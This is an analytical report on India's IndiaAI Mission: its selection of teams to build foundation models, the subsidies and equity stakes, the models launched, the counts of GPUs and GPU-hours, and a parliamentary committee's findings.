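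The newspaper Janmabhumi printed the text of the call. A panel would judge each team's record, technical approach, timetable, proposed uses, ethics, ability to scale and finances. No weights were published for these criteria. Applicants also had to say how much data they had, where they would get more, and whether they needed IndiaAI's help to find it. The panel would review proposals every month, first come, first served, and ask the shortlisted teams to present.

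In March, Prasada gave the Lok Sabha the first count of proposals to build Indian AI foundation models. By 15 February, 67 had come in, according to Business Standard's *Got 67 proposals to build Indian AI foundation models* (2025). The Mainstream reported that he said 22 were for large language or multimodal models and 45 were for small models in particular fields, mostly healthcare, education and financial services. He added that the teams had asked for GPUs as well as funding.

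IndiaAI had received 506 proposals by the 30 April deadline, according to its *Building India's Foundational AI Models*. Sachdeva reports in *From Proposals to Products* that 43 of them were for large language models that needed at least 2,000 GPUs each. Together, those 43 would have needed at least 86,000 GPUs at once, more than twice as many as the mission has ever offered, so IndiaAI had to turn most of them down regardless of quality.

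The IndiaAI Mission chose Sarvam AI first, on 26 April 2025, to build an open-source model with 120 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training. The Press Information Bureau announced three more companies on 30 May. Soket AI planned an open-source model for Indian languages, also with 120 billion parameters. Gnani AI planned a 14-billion-parameter voice model, and Gan AI planned a 70-billion-parameter text-to-speech model.

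The government chose eight more model builders in September: BharatGen, Tech Mahindra, Fractal Analytics, Avataar AI, Zenteiq, Genloop, Intellihealth and Shodh AI. Vaishnaw said the government now leaned towards small models for fields such as law, farming and materials science because it expected them to be more useful and more in demand (Aryan, *Govt picks 8 more startups to build indigenous LLMs, sectoral SLMs*). Two-thirds of the first 67 proposals had also been for small models.

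The 12 winners were 2.4% of the applicants. Sachdeva suspects that the process favours established companies and leading universities, but can't confirm it because IndiaAI has not published who applied.

### What a chosen team gets and gives

Under the call, IndiaAI supports a team with a grant, computing credits or both, and pays in stages as the team reaches agreed milestones. The team can also take money from investors, state governments and other ministries. It must become a company within 30 days if it isn't one already. It keeps the intellectual property in its model and may sell access to the model, while the government gets a permanent licence to use it for public purposes.

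The public pays for part of the model, the state can use it, and the company decides who else can. Sarvam and Soket planned to release their models openly, but the call's general terms did not require it.

The amount of support varies widely between groups. BharatGen won ₹988.6 crore, according to *India's Sovereign AI BharatGen Secures Rs 988.6 Crore under IndiaAI Mission*, a press release in The Tribune. If all of it came from the pillar for foundation models, BharatGen would take half of that pillar's five-year allocation. Sachdeva classes the award as a computing subsidy, in which case at least some of it may come from the computing pillar. For other groups, she gives a range from ₹2.61 crore to more than ₹100 crore.

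Under the call, IndiaAI might also invest more money later in return for shares, on terms that both sides accepted. In Sarvam's case, the government is now set to get 1–2% of the company for support it has already given, according to Free Press Journal's *Centre May Take 1-2% Stake In AI Startup Sarvam*, which cites The Economic Times. In exchange for subsidised GPUs, Sarvam gave the government compulsorily convertible debentures, which are debt that must convert into shares. The company was raising $300 million in June 2026 at a valuation of about $1.5 billion, so the stake would be worth $15 million to $30 million.

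The reported stake may help show whether Sarvam got a 40% subsidy or a full one. At ₹87 to the dollar, the reported 40% subsidy of ₹98.68 crore is about $11 million, or 0.8% of the company at that valuation. The whole computing bill of ₹246.71 crore is about $28 million, or 1.9%. The stake fits a full subsidy better. But debentures often convert at a discount, and nobody has published the terms of these, so the smaller subsidy remains possible.

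By then, Sarvam had raised $234 million of the new money, about 20 times the smaller subsidy. Sahdev could fairly argue that investors would have paid for the GPUs, but the government could reply that investors put money in only after it had helped Sarvam build something.

### Prasada's answer in December

Prasada summarised the mission's progress in a written reply to the Rajya Sabha, which the news agency IANS reported on 13 December in Lokmat Times' *India's AI strategy reflects PM Modi's vision of democratising technology* (2025). He said the mission had made over 38,000 GPUs available, chosen 12 organisations to build foundation models and launched AIKosh. It had also approved 30 AI applications, set up 27 data labs and approved 174 more labs. He also mentioned the AI governance guidelines the government had released on 5 November.

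The GPU count had risen by about 4,000 since Vaishnaw's starred answer in July, and the number of model builders had tripled. The figures of 30 applications and 174 further labs had not changed, but in July state authorities had only "nominated" the institutions that would host those labs. Prasada also said the mission had laid a solid foundation "in less than 18 months", although the Cabinet had approved it 21 months earlier. The phrase would have been correct until early September, so an official had probably copied it from an older text.

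In early 2025 Vaishnaw expected a "world-class" Indian model within nine or ten months, according to Indian Startup News' *Indian govt receives 67 proposals for domestic AI foundational models*. That period had ended by December, and IANS's account of Prasada's reply mentions 12 builders but no finished model. The first launches came in February 2026, and by July the government counted 20 model proposals, according to Indian Infrastructure's *Government identifies 20 indigenous AI model proposals under IndiaAI mission* (2026).

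## 2026: launched models, reported progress and outside checks

Prasada's 2026 answers were the first to report finished AI models. He also broke down the mission's projects by type of user and gave a total for the computing time it had granted. That total is very small compared with the number of GPUs on offer, and is almost certainly incomplete or wrong.

### What Prasada reported

On 25 March Prasada told the Lok Sabha that the mission had 38,231 GPUs on offer at about ₹65 an hour and had approved 190 projects. IANS reported the full breakdown:

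| Type of user | Projects | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Government entities | 78 | 41% |
| Startups and small or medium-sized companies | 46 | 24% |
| Early-stage startups | 30 | 16% |
| Academia and researchers | 27 | 14% |
| Students | 5 | 3% |
| Early-stage researchers | 4 | 2% |
| Total | 190 | 100% |

Prasada described the GPUs as a service for startups and academia, but government bodies had more projects than the two groups of startups combined. Projects vary greatly in size, so the table doesn't show who got the most computing time. News On AIR's *Total of 190 projects have been approved under India AI Mission* (2026) confirms the main figures and adds that one country makes most of the world's GPUs. India is trying to reduce its dependence on that country through a separate supercomputing programme that is developing processors based on RISC-V, an open chip design.

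Some of the March figures were targets. According to IANS, Prasada said the government "is supporting" 500 PhD scholars, 5,000 postgraduates and 8,000 undergraduates, but these are the numbers the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) hopes to reach. According to MeitY, Vaishnaw told the Lok Sabha in July that the mission had awarded 686 fellowships, about 5% of that total. Prasada also reported 27 working AI labs and 543 institutions approved for more, but Vaishnaw said that work was under way on only 188.

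ANI's *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026) reported Prasada's next major update to the Lok Sabha on 6 August. The mission had granted 93.18 lakh GPU-hours of subsidised computing to 237 projects. It had approved 15 suppliers and chosen 20 proposals for foundation models. Prasada also said 11 hackathons and innovation challenges had led to 62 prototypes and 20 AI tools in use at public institutions. Vaishnaw had counted 12 such competitions two weeks earlier, so one of the two answers is probably wrong.

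Prasada also gave the Rajya Sabha an answer on "sovereign" AI, most likely in March. Kashmir Life, a Srinagar news outlet, reported it without a date. The answer mentions investment announcements from the India AI Impact Summit, which ended on 20 February, and refers to 12 model builders rather than July's 20 proposals. Its chip factory figures also match those in the 25 March answer: ten approved, one in commercial production and three in pilot production.

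In that answer, the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology divided India's AI plans into five layers: applications, models, computing, infrastructure and energy. The last two go well beyond the IndiaAI Mission. The ministry expects data centres to need 13.56 gigawatts of power by 2031–32, compared with data centre capacity of about 1.5 gigawatts in 2025. It hopes small nuclear reactors will supply some of this power.

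### The models

By August, four of the mission's developers had released models. Sarvam AI had launched language models with 30 billion and 105 billion parameters, and a chat app called Indus. The larger model is smaller than the 120 billion parameters Sarvam originally planned, but it exceeds the mission's target of 100 billion. Gnani.ai had released a speech-to-speech model that replies to spoken input, and BharatGen had released several multilingual models.

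Prasada told the Rajya Sabha that one of these, BharatGen's Param2, supports 22 Indian languages and is strong in coding, reasoning and mathematics. Kashmir Life's account of the answer includes no test names or scores, so members cannot use it to compare Param2 with other models.

Avataar AI launched Varya, a video model with 14 billion parameters, on 12 June. In The Pioneer's *India won’t be second to anybody in developing AI models* (2026), the company's chief executive, Sravanth Aluru, says that Varya makes a video in 4 processing steps instead of 50 and that users get 211 seconds of video for ₹100. He describes it as ten times more efficient than leading models and also as 27 times faster and cheaper. He doesn't explain the difference between the two figures, which may measure different things, and neither measures video quality. S. Krishnan, MeitY's secretary, said at the launch that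 India "won't be second to anybody", but that claim needs much better evidence than a low price.

The newest release is Chariot-1, a pair of language and text-to-speech models that Krishnan launched on 26 November. IANS's *Govt launches indigenous Chariot-1 AI foundation models under IndiaAI Mission* (2026) describes the developer, Chariot Artificial Intelligence, as one of the mission's first four teams. The government named those teams as Sarvam, Soket, Gnani and Gan AI, so Chariot is presumably Soket or Gan AI under a new name.

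Chariot uses a shared alphabet called IndicShift. Indian languages are written in many scripts, but the scripts often have letters for the same sounds. A model normally treats the Hindi and Bengali letters for "ka" as unrelated symbols. IndicShift maps 1,012 characters from 12 scripts onto 350 shared letters, which makes it easier for a model to apply what it learns from a word in one language to related words in another.

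According to the developers, IndicShift needs up to 2.5 times fewer tokens for Indian text than OpenAI's GPT tokeniser. A passage that takes 1,000 tokens with OpenAI's system could take as few as 400, which requires less computing. They also report 5–8% better performance in Indian languages with the same amount of computing, and no loss in English or code. A second technique trains three sizes of a model together and is reportedly 62% faster than training them separately. These results compare training methods, so they don't show how Chariot-1 performs against rival models.

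Vaishnaw said in July that the 20 model proposals consisted of 12 large language models and eight small ones, while Prasada said in August that the 12 were large multimodal models. Neither label fits every model, since a video generator is not a language model and some language models handle only text. The difference is probably loose wording rather than a change of plan. The 12 large models are not necessarily the work of the 12 teams chosen in 2025, because the government favoured small models when it picked the last eight of those teams.

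### How much computing time has the mission granted?

The grants total 93.18 lakh (9.318 million) GPU-hours, equal to about 1,064 GPUs running for a year at 8,760 hours each. That is 2.8% of the 334.9 million hours that all 38,231 GPUs could supply in a year.

The reported total of GPU-hours for all 237 projects can't include all the computing that the mission has granted. Sarvam alone got 4,096 GPUs, reportedly for six months, which is about 17.9 million GPU-hours, or nearly twice that total. If the total were complete, it would mean the mission's GPUs were nearly idle.

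The obvious explanation is that MeitY left the model builders out of the total. Another is that an official wrote "lakh" instead of "million", which would make the real figure ten times larger. Other figures help to test these explanations. In March the Standing Committee on Communications and Information Technology put the computing subsidies allocated so far at about ₹1,085 crore and the average rate in the first tender at ₹115.85 per GPU-hour (*Impact of Emergence of Artificial Intelligence and Related Issues*, 2026). IndiaAI had allocated 22,754 GPUs by November 2025.

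| | If 93.18 lakh is correct | If it should be 93.18 million |
|---|---|---|
| Cost at ₹115.85 an hour | ₹108 crore | ₹1,079 crore |
| Average time on each of 22,754 GPUs | 17 days | 171 days |
| Share of one year's capacity | 2.8% | 28% |

The second column fits much better because its cost is within 1% of the subsidies allocated and 171 days is close to the length of Sarvam's booking. The subsidies can be compared with the full cost of the computing because most of the money goes to model builders, whose full costs the government covers.

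The match could still be a coincidence, since the figures come from different months. If the first column is right and leaves out the model builders, the other users would have received only about ₹43 crore in subsidies at the usual 40%. That is 4% of the total, which seems low given that the Takshashila Institution put the builders' share at "over 85%". Vaishnaw gave the same figure in July, but that doesn't help settle the question because the two ministers' answers often share text.

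The 2.8% figure is therefore not a reliable measure of how much of the mission's computing power is in use. Even 28% would be only a rough estimate, because users may take more than a year to use their hours or may never use some of them.

There is better evidence that demand is low. In October a senior official said there was "not enough uptake of GPUs in India right now", according to Business Standard's *Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms* (2026). Suppliers had asked to sell computing time abroad, and the government agreed so that they could stay profitable until Indian demand grew. The suppliers would have to charge foreign customers more than the mission's rates.

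MeitY also changed the terms of the latest tender round, which is for 10,000 GPUs. A second official told Business Standard that the government would buy five years of GPU time from the winning bidders and hand it out as users applied. Unlike the existing subsidy, this would commit the government to paying even for GPUs that nobody used.

Running 10,000 GPUs for five years would take 438 million GPU-hours and cost about ₹5,037 crore at ₹115 an hour, more than the mission's entire computing budget of ₹4,563 crore. One year would cost ₹1,007 crore, which would use up the whole mission's budget for 2026–27. Cheaper chips and payments from users would lower the government's cost. At ₹57 an hour, the rate the official gave for Intel's Gaudi 2 chip, the five-year total would be about ₹2,497 crore. The purchases would also run past the end of the five-year mission in 2029. Either the government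 plans to buy much less than all of the GPUs' time, or it will need more money.

### 38,231, 45,000 or 62,000 GPUs

Several totals for the mission's GPUs circulated in 2026. The most reliable is 38,231, which covers three tender rounds and 14 suppliers. Both Prasada and the parliamentary committee used it in March.

At the summit in February, the government announced that it would add 20,000 GPUs within weeks to the existing 38,000 or so, for a total of about 58,000. A later press report said that MeitY had added 24,000, for a total of 62,000. The government reportedly wants to reach 200,000 with private partners.

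The headline of Organiser's *India unveils 12 semiconductor projects worth Rs. 1.64lakh crore* (2026) gives a total of 45,000 GPUs in June, about 6,800 more than the official count. The higher figure may include part of a new tender round.

The higher totals probably include GPUs that companies had offered or promised but not yet made available. In August Sahdev still gave a figure of more than 38,000, and in October officials told Business Standard that the mission "will onboard" the latest 10,000. Business Standard also counted 14 successful bidders, one fewer than Prasada had reported in August.

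The government is also buying some computing power of its own. It invited bids on 31 October 2025 for a system at the National Informatics Centre's data centre in Shastri Park, Delhi. Officials were still evaluating the bids in March 2026, and by August MeitY had placed an order. The system will run at about 1.1 exaflops, or 1.1 billion billion calculations per second. If MeitY is counting the 16-bit calculations common in AI training, that is roughly equal to 1,100 Nvidia H100s. MeitY is also planning a separate cluster of 3,000 GPUs, mainly for strategic government work.

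### Centres of excellence

Indian ministries use the name "centre of excellence" for several unrelated centres. The Ministry of Education's three are not part of the mission. MeitY's National Informatics Centre set up an older AI centre that helps new products reach the market. In January 2025, Microsoft agreed to set up another centre of excellence under a partnership with IndiaAI, to promote AI in rural areas and smaller cities.

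The newest group is much larger. In July Vaishnaw said the government had approved a scheme for 58 AI centres of excellence, which it would set up with state governments and companies. In August Prasada said 22 had been "approved and initiated" in 13 states and union territories. The other 36 centres had apparently not started, and 23 of India's 36 states and union territories had no centre under way.

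### What the parliamentary committee found

The Standing Committee on Communications and Information Technology presented its report on AI on 30 March, five days after Prasada's Lok Sabha answer. The committee had been questioning MeitY and other ministries since January 2025. The report's chapter on the mission consists mostly of MeitY's written replies, many of them about a year old, so it is a weak outside check on the ministry's figures.

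Some of the committee's own findings are out of date too. One paragraph cites over 34,000 GPUs and four foundation models, while the next cites 38,231 GPUs and 12 model builders. The report also twice puts the mission's five-year budget under the heading "Total Expenditure", a mistake MeitY made in its February 2025 answer to Kartikeya Sharma.

The report does clear up how much support Sarvam received. According to MeitY, the government covers all of a model builder's computing costs, 40% as a grant and 60% in return for shares. It can also add funding worth up to 25% of those costs. Sarvam's reported subsidy of ₹98.68 crore was therefore just the grant, and the unnamed source who called the computing free was also right.

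The remaining ₹148 crore of Sarvam's computing costs is about $17 million at ₹87 to the dollar, or 1.1% of the company's $1.5 billion valuation. This fits the 1–2% stake that Free Press Journal reported.

MeitY also told the committee how the government would make sure that the mission was effective, which Shashank Mani had asked in December 2024 without getting an answer. A governing board reviews the mission at least once a year. A steering committee checks the mission's finances every six months and recommends when to release money, and a third body monitors each part of the programme. Whether or not these bodies have changed anything, MeitY could easily have described them to Mani in a sentence or two.

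The report lists targets that rarely appear in Prasada's answers. For example, the mission is supposed to finance 1,050 startups under its third-largest pillar, startup financing. In March Prasada mentioned ten startups, all in an accelerator programme in France. MeitY also planned data teams in 50 ministries and departments and had placed chief AI and data officers in three ministries.

The committee identified computing, basic skills and data as the main barriers to AI in India, and called access to data the most significant. This supports Sahdev's case for spending more on datasets. But the committee did not recommend moving any money. It mostly hoped for further progress and asked MeitY for updates, including on its plans for new GPUs. The order for the Delhi system is one such update.

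The committee was firmer about the misuse of AI, and urged the government to consider a comprehensive law against it and possible age limits on some platforms. It also wanted AI scholarships to start at school.

### Public events and the next session

Prasada has also represented the mission outside Parliament. In August 2024 he chaired a discussion on AI startups with investors, incubators, state bodies and founders. MeitY described the discussion's purpose to the committee but did not quote him. According to Digital India, he also joined the closing press conference of the February 2026 summit, where Vaishnaw summarised the results. The official accounts of these events, like the written answers, include little about his own views.

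Members of Parliament have had few recent chances to question Prasada. Parliament held a special sitting from 30 November to 3 December, with the Lok Sabha meeting from the first day and the Rajya Sabha due to join on 2 December, according to Webindia123's *Govt moves to reconvene Parliament from November 30 to December 3* (2026). The sitting had no Question Hour (Hindustan Times, *No Question Hour, Zero Hour during special 4-day Parliament sitting*, 2026), so members couldn't use it to ask about Chariot-1 or the five-year GPU purchases.

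The winter session will run from 21 to 30 December, according to *Centre to convene short Winter Session from December 21 to 30* (Nair, 2026). If MeitY keeps to its usual days, it will answer questions in the Lok Sabha on 23 and 30 December. Its usual day in the Rajya Sabha is Friday, and the only Friday in the session is 25 December, Christmas Day.
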